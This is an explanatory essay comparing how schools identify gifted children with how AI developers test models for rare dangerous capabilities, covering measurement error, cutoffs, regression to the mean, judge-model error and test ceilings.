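# What gifted identification shows about testing AI systems for rare extreme capabilities

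## What talent searches and dangerous-capability tests try to measure

Schools use gifted identification to decide which pupils need teaching beyond the ordinary curriculum. Talent searches do this across many schools. The organiser, often a university, invites children who did very well on an ordinary school test to take a harder one, and offers special courses to the highest scorers. Psychologists have studied both for decades and know a good deal about how a test can misjudge a child at the top of the scale.

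AI developers face a newer version of the problem. Before releasing a model, they run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it can do something that could cause serious harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or speeding up AI research without oversight. Like the school, the developer has to turn scores into a yes-or-no decision. Some test errors hide extreme ability, some exaggerate it, and some are equally likely to do either. Both fields share the question of which errors have which effect, and whether those that psychometricians (specialists in the theory of testing) have documented in children also occur in tests of AI systems.

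### How a school gets from a score to a decision

American school districts usually identify gifted children in phases. *Identification*, a guide from the US National Association for Gifted Children (NAGC), lists nomination, screening and placement. Teachers, parents or the pupils themselves make nominations. Staff then review some mixture of intelligence tests, achievement tests, grades, rating scales and portfolios before someone decides who gets a place. The simplest rule for that decision is a cutoff, the observed score at which the school flags a child. Schools often set it at the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile.

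Talent searches add a harder test because a strong ten-year-old may get every item right on a test for ten-year-olds, and that score doesn't show how much more the child can do. In above-level testing, the child takes a test designed for older students, so that the ceiling lies above the child's ability.

Even a good test does not settle identification by itself. Callahan, Renzulli and colleagues (2012), in *Considerations for Identification of Gifted and Talented Students*, insist that people make the decisions and that instruments only supply data. They also warn selection committees against fooling themselves about how they decide. A district may believe that it weighs nominations, ratings and test scores together, but if a nomination only qualifies a student for an IQ test and the IQ score alone decides, the district is using a single cutoff.

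### How a developer gets from results to a decision

AI developers publish their procedures in policies that share a general form. Google DeepMind (2024) described it in three steps: name the capability levels that would call for new safeguards, test models often enough to have warning before one reaches such a level, and apply the safeguards when a model passes the early-warning tests. The company's current policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), still starts from capability levels. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, covers at least a dozen developers, and most of their policies compare evaluation results with thresholds of this kind. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these voluntary policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the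 Governance of AI.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington research institute CSIS, considers a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". An impressive skill may not meet that test, and whether it does depends on who is using the model. A state laboratory with its own experts may gain little from a system that would give a novice most of what they need to cause harm.

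OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) describes step by step how a score leads to a decision. It defines two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology if it gives someone with only basic technical training enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

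Nobody can safely test that sentence directly, so OpenAI tests stand-ins, such as questions about how to troubleshoot the laboratory work involved. Each automated evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a cutoff score that the company sets beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The results go into a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" with expert testers, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. It weighs all the evidence, not only the scores, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

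Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves more open. It contains a table of capability thresholds, but the company writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed one. The policy instead calls for a reasoned case about risk, which the chief executive and a designated officer judge. Anthropic is candid about this, but it means that outsiders cannot check a score against a cutoff fixed in advance. Earlier that year, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

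### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

If a child could sit the same test many times without learning anything in between, the scores would scatter around an average. That average is the true score. The observed score is what the child gets on the day, and classical test theory writes it as

X = T + E,

where X is the observed score, T the true score and E a random error that averages zero. Illness or tiredness on the day of the test goes into E. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores:

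reliability = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)).

It runs from 0, where the scores are pure noise, to 1, where there is no noise at all.

The threshold is the level of real ability that matters for the decision. The cutoff is a number on the test, and the two need not coincide. Suppose a school tests all of its 1,000 pupils because it wants the 100 with the highest true scores, and suppose for now that true scores on this test reflect real ability. The test is a very good one, with a reliability of 0.95, and scores follow a bell curve. The school flags the 100 highest observed scores. On average it will get this:

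| | True score above the threshold | True score below the threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 84 (correct) | 16 (false alarms) | 100 |
| Not flagged | 16 (misses) | 884 (correct) | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of children truly above the threshold whom the test flags, here 84 out of 100, or 84%. The 16 it misses are false negatives. The incorrect identification rate is the share of flagged children who are truly below the threshold, here 16 out of 100, or 16%. It is easily confused with the false positive rate, which divides the 16 wrongly flagged children by all 900 below the threshold and is under 2%. Almost any test looks good on the false positive rate when so few children are above the threshold.

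Misses and false alarms are equal in number only because the school flags exactly as many children as it is looking for, so each missed child's place goes to a child flagged by mistake. If the school lowers the cutoff and flags 150 children, it will find about 97 of the 100 and miss 3, but about 53 of the 150 will be flagged by mistake, an incorrect identification rate of 35%. The test's accuracy stays the same. Google DeepMind's early-warning evaluations allow the same choice through an "alert threshold", a score that can be set below the level of real concern.

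The assumption that true scores reflect real ability is much weaker for AI systems. A model's true score is its average over many runs with the same prompts, tools and computing budget. A developer could know that average exactly and still misjudge the danger, because someone with better tools may get more out of the same model. Bringing out a system's best performance is called elicitation. OpenAI tries to approximate what a determined attacker could extract by using the highest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best supporting software it has. Even so, it treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

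Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, turn this into a general rule. A model that completes a task has the ability, but the tester learns much less from a failure, because further training or a new way of using the model might turn it into a success. They conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on ability under the current approach to testing. That may be too strong for a weak model that many skilled people have tried hard to get better results from. The rule also needs a qualification, because a success counts only if the model really did the task and didn't, for example, find the answers somewhere.

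### Three meanings of "rare"

People who speak of a rare extreme capability can mean three different things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Calling a capability rare may mean that few test-takers in a population have it. By definition, one child in a hundred is above the 99th percentile, even if the test is perfect. Random error causes mistakes here because many children are just below a high cutoff and few are above it. Screening by teacher nomination also causes mistakes, since a brilliant child whom no teacher nominates may never take the test. NAGC warns that requiring nomination can push the share of gifted pupils missed above 60%. This kind of rarity is hard to apply to AI, because a developer tests a small number of models that are not a random sample of any population. A school's threshold is also often relative, such as the top tenth, while OpenAI's is absolute,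 so every leading model might exceed it in a given year, or none might.

Or they may mean that the ability lies far beyond the range the test was designed to measure. Such an ability need not be rare. If ten companies all have models that answer every question correctly, a perfect score is ordinary, but nobody can tell from it how much harder a question those models could answer. Ceiling effects are a problem of this kind, both in pencil-and-paper tests and in tests of AI agents. So is range restriction, the change in a correlation when the data include only part of the full range of scores. A test that predicts achievement well across a whole school may predict it poorly, or appear to, among the top few pupils.

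In the remaining sense of "rare", the test-taker can succeed but seldom does. If a model can break into a certain system on one try in a hundred, a tester who runs only ten tries has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes and recording that the model can't do it. An attacker with a thousand tries would almost certainly get in. Rare successes matter in AI testing because one is enough for some kinds of harm, whereas schools have little reason to consider them, since they want to know what a pupil can do on most days.

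Poor testing conditions are a separate category from these. A sick child or a badly prompted model scores too low at any level of ability, and a child who has already practised the test items scores too high.

### What a miss costs and what a false alarm costs

A gifted child who is missed spends years in lessons that are too easy. This loss may not be evenly spread. NAGC reports that in 2017–2018 Black students' share of the pupils identified as gifted was only 55% of their share of the school population, although missed talent is not the only possible reason for such a gap. Schools can look again, however. NAGC recommends repeating identification over a child's schooling, and Callahan and colleagues want every system to include appeals to reviewers who have not yet formed an opinion. The harm from wrongly identifying a child as gifted depends on the programme. It is easier for an unready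 child to leave an after-school club than to move back after skipping a grade.

If a test misses a dangerous capability, however, a second test may come too late. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it tracks only capabilities whose harms would be immediate or beyond remedy. False alarms also have more serious consequences than in most schools. OpenAI's rule at the Critical level is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic adds that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. A company that wants to keep building has an obvious interest in that argument, but that interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

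The comparison can be put as a rule. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that the ability lies above the threshold. Flagging is the cheaper choice on average whenever

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, testers should flag a case when p, the probability that the capability is present, exceeds a half. If a miss is 99 times as bad, they should flag it when p exceeds 1%. No one knows how much worse a miss is for an AI system, but where one could kill thousands of people, the right threshold seems very unlikely to be near a half.

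Developers sometimes restrict work on a model before they have confirmed that it has a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It did not conclude that Astra had reached the Critical threshold until 1 September, after more tests, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

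## Why noisy scores miss many people above a high cutoff

The school with 1,000 pupils missed 16 of the 100 children it was looking for, even though every pupil took the test and the test was about as reliable as such tests get. Random error alone caused those misses. The number of children a school misses this way depends on the size of the error and the height of the cutoff.

### The size of the error

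Reliability expresses the amount of error only as a share of variance. A school that wants to know how far off a single child's score may be needs the answer in points, which is the standard error of measurement:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability).

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely the observed scores spread. IQ scores have a mean of 100 and an SD of 15, so an IQ test has a standard error of 3.4 points if its reliability is 0.95, 4.7 points if it is 0.90, and 6.7 points if it is 0.80. On the test with a reliability of 0.90, a child whose true score is 130 will score below 125 about one time in seven.

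Classical test theory assumes that measurement errors are uncorrelated with true scores. Its simplest version also assumes that errors are typically the same size for every child. This is doubtful near the top of a test, where few items are hard enough to distinguish between children.

McBee, Peters and Miller (2016), in *The Impact of the Nomination Stage on Gifted Program Identification*, show what these errors do to a yes-or-no decision. They tested no children. They assumed that true and observed scores follow bell curves and calculated the sensitivity of a school's test:

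| Reliability | Top 10% (90th percentile) | Top 5% (95th percentile) | Top 1% (99th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.843 | 0.815 | 0.763 |
| 0.90 | 0.776 | 0.738 | 0.665 |
| 0.80 | 0.680 | 0.628 | 0.530 |
| 0.70 | 0.604 | 0.541 | 0.428 |

A school that uses a test with a reliability of 0.80 to find its top 1% of students will miss almost half of them. McBee and colleagues regard 0.95 as roughly the highest reliability test designers can achieve, and they write that most instruments schools use for identification are less reliable than that.

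Misses become more common as the cutoff rises because the children above a high cutoff are closer to it. Children above the 90th percentile are on average about 7 IQ points over the cutoff, while those above the 99th are only about 5 points over, so the same amount of bad luck on test day drops more of them below it. There are also relatively more children just below a high cutoff who could take a place with a little luck. For every 100 children above the 99th percentile, about 130 are within five points below it, compared with about 70 for the 90th percentile.

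### Random error does not make the gifted look fewer

In each of these cases, as in the school with 1,000 pupils, the incorrect identification rate equals the share of gifted children missed, because the cutoff and the threshold are at the same percentile. With a reliability of 0.80 and a cutoff at the 99th percentile, the school misses 47% of the gifted children, and 47% of the children it flags are not gifted.

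If the school instead uses the same IQ score for both, random error makes gifted children look more common than they are. Error spreads out the observed scores, so more children score above any high cutoff. On a test with a reliability of 0.90, about 228 children in 10,000 will score above 130, but only about 175 have true scores above 130.

So random error can't explain why a school identifies too few gifted children. The cause must be something that systematically lowers the number identified, such as a test ceiling or a rule that a teacher must nominate a child before testing.

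### Lowering the cutoff

A school that cares more about misses than about false alarms can keep its threshold and lower its cutoff. Suppose it tests 10,000 children with a reliability of 0.90 and wants the 100 with the highest true scores. The same bell-curve model gives these results:

| Cutoff | Flagged | Found | Missed | False alarms | Incorrect identification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | 100 | 67 | 33 | 33 | 33% |
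| 98th percentile | 200 | 88 | 12 | 112 | 56% |
| 97th percentile | 300 | 95 | 5 | 205 | 68% |
| 95th percentile | 500 | 99 | 1 | 401 | 80% |

Lowering the cutoff to the 95th percentile raises sensitivity from 0.665 to about 0.99, but four in five of the flagged children are then false alarms. Most of the gain comes from the first reduction in the cutoff. Moving it down to the 98th percentile finds 21 more children and adds 79 false alarms, whereas going from the 97th to the 95th finds 4 more and adds 196. Whether lowering the cutoff is worthwhile depends on what the school does with the flagged children. If it gives them a second test, 400 false alarms may take up only some staff time.

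The school could instead reduce the error itself. If a child takes two equivalent versions of a test with a reliability of 0.80, the errors partly cancel, and the average of the two scores has a reliability of about 0.89. At the 99th percentile, this raises sensitivity from 0.53 to about 0.65 without flagging more children. Lowering the cutoff can raise sensitivity much more.

### Regression to the mean

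A child who scores 145 on an IQ test probably has a true score below 145. There are many more children with true scores around 140 than around 150, so a score of 145 is more often a 140 with good luck than a 150 with bad luck. The psychologist Truman Kelley's formula estimates the true score by pulling the observed score towards the population mean M:

estimated true score = M + reliability × (X − M).

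With a mean of 100 and a reliability of 0.90, the estimate is 100 + 0.90 × 45 = 140.5. The uncertainty around it, the standard error of estimation, is

SD × √(reliability × (1 − reliability)) = 15 × √(0.90 × 0.10) = 4.5 points.

The true score therefore has a 95% chance of being between about 132 and 149, and only about a one-in-six chance of being 145 or more. If the child takes an equivalent test next week, the best prediction of that score is also 140.5. This is regression to the mean, and it happens even though the child has not changed.

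Kelley's formula also gives p, the probability that a child's true score is above the cutoff, which is needed for a decision rule that weighs misses against false alarms. On the same test, a child who scores exactly 130 has an estimated true score of 127 and about a 25% chance of a true score above 130. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, that chance is too low to flag the child. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule flags children who score about 122 or higher.

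Over longer periods, real changes in ability add to the effect. Hunter College Elementary School in New York admits very young children based on IQ tests. Its pupils from 1948 to 1960 had an average IQ of 157 when they were selected. *Genius Revisited Revisited*, an essay about a follow-up study of those pupils, uses the correlation between early-childhood and adult IQ to estimate that their adult average would be around 133. That correlation is well below the reliability of a good test because it reflects differences in how fast children develop as well as noise in the scores. Pupils selected at age five are therefore much less exceptional as a group in adulthood than their admission scores suggest, even if the test measured them accurately at the time.

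### Terman and the missing Nobel laureates

The best-known misses in gifted identification come from a study that the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman began in 1921. Terman searched California's schools for children with very high IQs and followed 1,528 of them into adulthood. None won a Nobel Prize, but two children the study tested and rejected, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later won it in physics. Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think* counts the two rejections against Terman's whole approach.

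*Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold* (Warne, Larsen and Clark, 2020) simulated Terman's selection from a population of 168,000 candidates, accounting for the reliability of the IQ scores and the relationship between IQ and winning a Nobel Prize. In the simulation, Terman was unlikely to select any future laureate, mostly because laureates are so rare and the minimum IQ was so high. The changes that would have let him select one or both of the future laureates he missed were not practical.

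Rough arithmetic makes the result less surprising. Terman selected about 0.9% of the candidates. If his procedure had picked future laureates at 20 times that rate, each would have had an 18% chance of selection, and the study would still have missed both laureates about two times in three. The Hunter essay applies similar reasoning to the school, whose follow-up study also found no laureates. Even if each of 600 pupils had a one-in-600 chance of a Nobel, which is hundreds of times the national rate, there would be a 37% chance that none of them won.

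But random error in the test is not enough to explain Shockley's childhood score. The essay puts it about 11 points below Terman's nominal minimum. If the test had a reliability of 0.90, a child with a true score at the minimum would score that low only about once in a hundred sittings. The essay mentions that Terman's test relied heavily on verbal ability and that childhood scores are unstable. Shockley's IQ may also really have been below the minimum, and a great physicist may not need a higher one. Warne and colleagues conclude that predicting eminence takes a variety of measures, some of them not cognitive.

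The distinction matters for any test used as a proxy for something else. In McBee's calculations, a missed child is one whose true score on the test is above the threshold but whose observed score is not. Terman's critics use the term for a child who scores low and achieves something great decades later. A perfectly reliable IQ test would eliminate the first kind of miss but might still leave both laureates out of the study.

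### Does a new AI system have a mean to regress to?

To use Kelley's formula, a tester needs data on the population the test-taker comes from. National norms will do for a child. Earlier AI models, the obvious population for a new model, are a poor guide because each generation tends to be better than the last.

Suppose earlier models averaged 40% on some test, with true scores that had an SD of 15 points, and the standard error of measurement is 3 points. A new model scores 70%. Kelley's formula gives a reliability of 225 / (225 + 9) = 0.96 and an estimate of 68.8%, a little below the observed score. Now suppose the developer has plotted scores against time and training effort, and the trend predicts 75% for this model, with an SD of 5 points around the trend. The tester should then pull the score towards 75%, with a weight on the new evidence of 25 / (25 + 9) = 0.74:

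75 + 0.74 × (70 − 75) = 71.3%.

Shrinking a new model's score towards the average of older models lowers the estimate, which would make a developer more likely to miss a dangerous capability. This would be justified only if models did not improve. Shrinking towards the trend raises the estimate and is a better approach, but if progress speeds up, the forecast will be too low and will make the estimate too low as well. Where the trend is uncertain and the test is precise, neither correction makes much difference, and a developer may as well report the score with its margin of error.

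Regression to the mean occurs in AI testing when someone selects a result for its high score. If a company tests ten versions of a model and publishes the best result, part of that result is probably luck, as with the child who scored 145. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) cites evidence that developers have exploited a public leaderboard this way, and estimates that better-designed scoring would reduce the room for such exploitation by about 43%. This error exaggerates ability, but it should matter less in a dangerous-capability evaluation, where the developer tests the model it intends to release and has no reason to hope for a high score.

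### Where the random error in AI tests comes from

Reliability is an awkward statistic for AI tests because it depends on the group being tested. An IQ test with a standard error of 4.7 points has a reliability of 0.90 in the general population. In a selective school whose pupils' true scores have an SD of only 5 points, its reliability is about 0.53, although it measures each child just as precisely.

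*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows the same problem with AI judges, models that grade other models' answers. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against ten-point checklists. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.52, which looks poor, but it was also 0.52 for the correct verdicts, which contained no error. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. A developer with only a handful of leading models to compare learns more from an error bar in score points than from a reliability coefficient.

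Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to calculate one. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that the developer might have used. If a model gets a share s of n independent questions right, the standard error is

√(s × (1 − s) / n).

A model that solves 60% of 40 hacking tasks has a standard error of 7.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 75%. Related questions widen this interval. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times what the simple formula gave. Hacking tasks that use the same software or the same kind of flaw could well have the same effect.

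This treats the choice of questions as a source of error, which the definition of a true score as the average over repetitions of one test leaves out. Performance on a fixed test and performance across the questions it could have included are both legitimate quantities, and Messing notes that the US standards agency NIST now distinguishes them. The second is more relevant for dangerous capabilities, because attackers will not restrict themselves to the developer's 40 tasks.

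Running the same questions again removes only part of the error. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance between answers to the same question) / n.

Repeated runs shrink the second term but do not change the first. How much that helps depends on the test. If a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, a second run cuts the single-run variance by a third, and unlimited runs would cut it by two thirds.

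Repeated runs added little precision on a coding test examined in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 99 programming problems to 16 models, five times each under two different prompts. On average, a model either passed all five times or failed all five times on 80% of the problems, which left little variation for repetition to average out. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. In the resulting ranking, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models were too close to separate. Zhou and colleagues used a setting that makes a model's answers less varied than usual, and they warn that repetition may help more at other settings or on a test with more problems of middling difficulty. Still, a developer who wants a more precise average will usually do better to add new tasks than to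 rerun old ones. In tests for dangerous capabilities, though, rerunning can reveal a success that the model achieves only rarely.

### When the grader adds error

Many AI tests are scored by a judge model instead of an answer key, and the choice of judge can affect the result more than the choice of questions. Messing analysed 141 items from a safety benchmark, each a prompt with a model's response, which three AI judges had rated as safe or unsafe. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and their disagreements over particular items for another 16.7%. On a multiple-choice test with an answer key, about 80% of the variance came from the questions.

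Adding questions does not reduce error that comes from the judge. A developer who uses one judge and a thousand questions will get a narrow confidence interval that leaves out this error. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, standard errors that did not account for the judge and the wording of the prompt were 53% to 70% too small. Using three judges and three wordings roughly halved the standard error of the safety result, at nine times the cost.

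Other measurements make grading error look small, but they cover only repeated grading by the same judge or panel. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools, ran two agents three times each and found that their success rates had standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points. Rerunning only the judge on fixed recordings of the agents' attempts gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which uses a panel of three judge models, the variance from sampling new answers was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance from grading. Messing measured the effect of switching to a different judge. Rerunning the same judge can't reveal that it is too strict if it is equally strict every time.

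Zhu's judge had the opposite bias. It credited answers with points they did not contain 10.4% of the time, and missed points they did contain only 0.1% of the time. Because these errors do not average zero, they raise the true score and are not part of E. A tester can find them only by comparing the judge's verdicts with correct ones.

### Random error near a danger threshold

Suppose a developer is worried about any model that can solve at least 60% of all hacking tasks of a certain kind, and flags a model if it solves at least 60% of a sample of 40. A model with a real success rate of 65% will fall short of the cutoff about one time in five. With 160 tasks, that would happen about one time in twelve. The developer could also keep the 40 tasks and lower the cutoff to 50%, which would reduce the chance of missing this model to about 2%. But a harmless model with a real success rate of 45%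 would then be flagged almost one time in three, up from one time in 25.

Testing AI models involves the same trade-off the school faces, but there is no large group of other test-takers just below the cutoff, and nothing guarantees that misses and false alarms will balance. The outcome depends on how far each new model's ability is from the threshold. If models improve in small steps, the first one past the threshold will be only slightly above it, and a cutoff set at the threshold will miss it almost half the time. A false alarm also does less harm in that situation, because the next model would have needed the same safeguards anyway. If ability jumps by 30 points from one model to the next, random error of this size will seldom change the decision.

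## How a test ceiling hides differences at the top

A ceiling effect is the loss of information that occurs when a test has too few items hard enough for the strongest test-takers. It only holds scores down, unlike random error, which pushes some up and others down. Rosen's *What is Above-Grade-Level Testing?* compares it to putting ten adults in a room with a four-foot ceiling. They all have to crouch, so an observer can tell that each is taller than four feet but not who is tallest.

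Suppose a class of able pupils takes a test with a maximum score of 100. If the test had enough harder questions, their scores would follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and an SD of 10. With the ceiling, everyone in the top half of the class scores exactly 100, so a pupil who would have reached 102 gets the same mark as one who would have reached 125. The class average falls to 96 and the SD to 5.8.

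A test ceiling also hides progress. If a year of good teaching adds 10 points to every pupil's ability, the class's average score rises by only about 3, from 96 to 99. Hujar (2022) argues in *Combatting Ceiling Effects* that measuring able pupils' growth more accurately would ease the pressure accountability testing puts on their teachers.

Random error widens the spread of scores but averages out over repeated sittings. A ceiling narrows the spread, and repeated testing doesn't correct this because the ceiling's effect is part of the true score. A child who gets 100 every time has a true score of 100 and no measurement error, even if that child could solve much harder items.

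### Measuring the loss with item response theory

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that give the probability of success on an item from the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. In the two-parameter logistic model, that probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the child's ability and b is the item's difficulty on the same scale. Researchers usually count ability in SDs from the population average, so 0 is average and 2 corresponds to an IQ of 130. A child whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The other parameter, a, is the item's discrimination: the larger it is, the more steeply the chance of success rises with ability.

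A tester learns most from an item when its outcome is most in doubt. The model captures this in the item's information, which is

a²p(1 − p)

and reaches its maximum when p is 0.5. The standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total information from all the items. For a test of 20 items, all with a = 1 and a difficulty of 2, the model gives:

| Ability | Chance of success on each item | Expected score out of 20 | Standard error of ability | Chance of a perfect score |
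|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10.0 | 0.45 | about 1 in a million |
| 3 | 73% | 14.6 | 0.50 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 88% | 17.6 | 0.69 | 8% |
| 5 | 95% | 19.1 | 1.05 | 38% |
| 6 | 98% | 19.6 | 1.68 | 70% |

At an ability of 2 the standard error is equivalent to about 7 IQ points, and at 5 it is equivalent to about 16.

Hardly anyone has an ability of 5, but the formula depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so that row also describes a child with an IQ of 145 who takes a test pitched at the average child. On such a grade-level test, a child with an IQ of 115 can expect 4.6 more right answers than a child with an IQ of 100, but a child with an IQ of 160 can expect only 0.6 more than a child with an IQ of 145.

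Scores near the ceiling also look deceptively steady. If the average child took this test repeatedly, the number of right answers would vary with an SD of 2.2. For the child with an IQ of 145, the SD would be just under 1. Someone who judged the test by the consistency of its scores would think it measured the second child better.

Under the model, adding more items of average difficulty helps a little, because a child at 145 gets about one in 20 wrong and a child at 160 about one in 55. About 110 of these items would measure the child at 145 as precisely as 20 items of the right difficulty. But this works only if the errors reflect ability. A very able child may lose marks through boredom or haste, and 90 more easy items are unlikely to prevent either.

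### Why a perfect score gives no estimate

The standard way to estimate ability is maximum likelihood, which picks the value of θ that makes the child's answers most probable. On the grade-level test, getting 11 items right instead of 10 raises a child's estimate by 3 IQ points, while getting 19 right instead of 18 raises it by 11 points, to 144.

A score of 20 out of 20 gives no finite estimate of a child's IQ, because a higher IQ always fits the score better. The probability of a perfect score is 38% at an IQ of 145, 70% at 160 and 87% at 175, and it keeps rising towards 100%. The score does set a lower bound, since a child with an IQ below 127 would get everything right less than 5% of the time.

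The tester can get a finite estimate by adding a prior, a distribution of the abilities that seemed plausible before the test. Kelley's formula does much the same when it pulls a score towards the population mean. If the prior is the general population, the most likely IQ for a child with a perfect score is 132. The estimate rises to 145 for the same answers if the prior is instead a gifted programme whose pupils average 130 with an SD of 15, and this difference comes entirely from the prior.

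Researchers who study groups can use a different correction. McBee (2010), in *Modeling Outcomes With Floor or Ceiling Effects*, explains the Tobit model, a form of regression in which every pupil has a latent score that the test records only up to the ceiling c:

latent score = value predicted by the regression + normally distributed error

recorded score = latent score or c, whichever is smaller.

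A Tobit model uses the actual score of each pupil below the ceiling, but for a pupil at the ceiling it uses only the probability that the latent score is at or above the ceiling. An ordinary regression would treat a ceiling score of 100 as the pupil's exact latent score. In the class whose top half all scored 100, a Tobit model would recover the latent scores' mean of 100 and SD of 10.

The model can do this only by assuming that the hidden half of the class mirrors the visible half. If three pupils were far beyond anything a bell curve predicts, the estimates would be the same, and no one could detect the error from the data. The model also can't show which of the pupils who scored 100 is the most able.

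Hujar tested the correction on scores from an above-level adaptive test, which chooses each item based on the child's earlier answers. After Hujar imposed an artificial ceiling on these scores, the Tobit model's estimates of growth came close to those from the full scores. This is encouraging for group averages, but a correction that works for pupils just above a ceiling may still fail for pupils far above it.

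### When a ceiling leads to a wrong decision

Many schools can ignore a test's ceiling. If a school wants to identify the top tenth of its pupils and the ceiling is near the 99th percentile, the ceiling hides differences only between children whom the school will flag anyway. The ceiling becomes a problem when the school's threshold is close to it or above it.

Suppose a district wants to find children with an IQ above 145, so it gives the 20-item grade-level test to 10,000 children and flags every perfect score. About 14 of the children have an IQ above 145. About 65 get perfect scores, but only 6 of those are above 145. The district misses more than half of the children it wants, and 90% of those it flags are below the threshold. It could lower the cutoff but not raise it, because 20 is the highest possible score. An AI developer faces the same limit when a dangerous capability is above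 the level a saturated test can measure.

VanTassel-Baska (2000), in *The On-going Dilemma of Effective Identification Practices in Gifted Education*, criticises districts that respond to a surplus of candidates by raising the cutoff on a grade-level test from the 95th percentile to the 98th. Near a ceiling, those two percentiles may be only an item or two apart, so one mistake can decide whether a child gets a place. Such a test can also hide large differences. According to VanTassel-Baska, gifted pupils may differ by as much as three standard deviations, and reading levels in a single fifth-grade gifted class could range from seventh grade to college.

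### From Child E to the talent searches

The obvious remedy is a harder test, and psychologists used harder tests long before they had item response theory. *Discovering highly gifted students* (Hansen, 1992) describes a case from psychologist Leta Hollingworth's work. A child known as Child E had a measured IQ of 187, which looked like an underestimate, so the child then took college-level tests and the Army Alpha, a test written for American recruits in the First World War.

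Julian Stanley, a specialist in measurement and statistics at Johns Hopkins University, turned such improvisation into a system. He describes how it began in Benbow and Lubinski's *Intellectual Talent* (1996), a collection of papers in his honour. In 1968 a computer science instructor told him about Joseph Bates, an eighth-grader taking a summer course at the university. Stanley reasoned that a boy who could handle college-level material could also take college-level tests. In January 1969 he gave Bates, then 13, the SAT, the American college entrance test, and the scores were startlingly high. The high schools Stanley approached thought it ridiculous to let Bates take their most advanced courses, so Bates enrolled at Johns Hopkins instead and had a master's degree at 17.

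In March 1972, after a second boy had done equally well, Stanley's group ran the first talent search. It gave the mathematics section of the SAT to 450 seventh- and eighth-graders from the Baltimore area, all in the top 5% in ability. Daniel Keating, then one of Stanley's doctoral students, told Nature (2016) that the first big surprise was how many of them could solve problems they had never seen in class.

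Stanley was also thinking of Shockley and Alvarez, the two physicists whom Terman's study had rejected. According to Nature, he suspected that Terman would have found them with a reliable test of quantitative reasoning. A higher ceiling would not have helped Shockley, who scored below Terman's minimum. The SAT's mathematics section measured a different ability and also had a higher ceiling, so we can't tell from the success of the talent searches how much each change contributed.

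The SAT spread out the scores of children whom an ordinary school test would put together in the 99th percentile. Each section is scored from 200 to 800. Stanley estimated that a child who reached 500 in mathematics before turning 13 was in at least the top 1% of the age group. A score of 700 marked about one child in 10,000. The Jack Kent Cooke Foundation's *Above-Level Testing is an Important Tool for Assessing the Educational Needs* (2018) illustrates this with three pupils who all score near the top of a grade-level test but far apart on the SAT.

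The programmes that grew out of the searches used these differences. VanTassel-Baska, who ran the search at Northwestern University, recommends in a chapter of Benbow and Lubinski's collection that pupils who score below 400 take honours-level classes in their stronger subject. For those who score 600 or more, her recommendations include individual programmes of study, mentors and skipping grades. The collection's chapters give different figures, from 140,000 to 200,000, for the number of pupils taking part each year by the mid-1990s. *Above-Level Testing in K-12 Schools* (2025) argues for applying the lessons of the searches in ordinary schools.

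### How good the evidence for above-level testing is

Advocates of above-level testing claim that a harder test distinguishes among able children, measures them more precisely, measures the same ability in them as in older students, and leads to better teaching. Some of these claims have better support than others.

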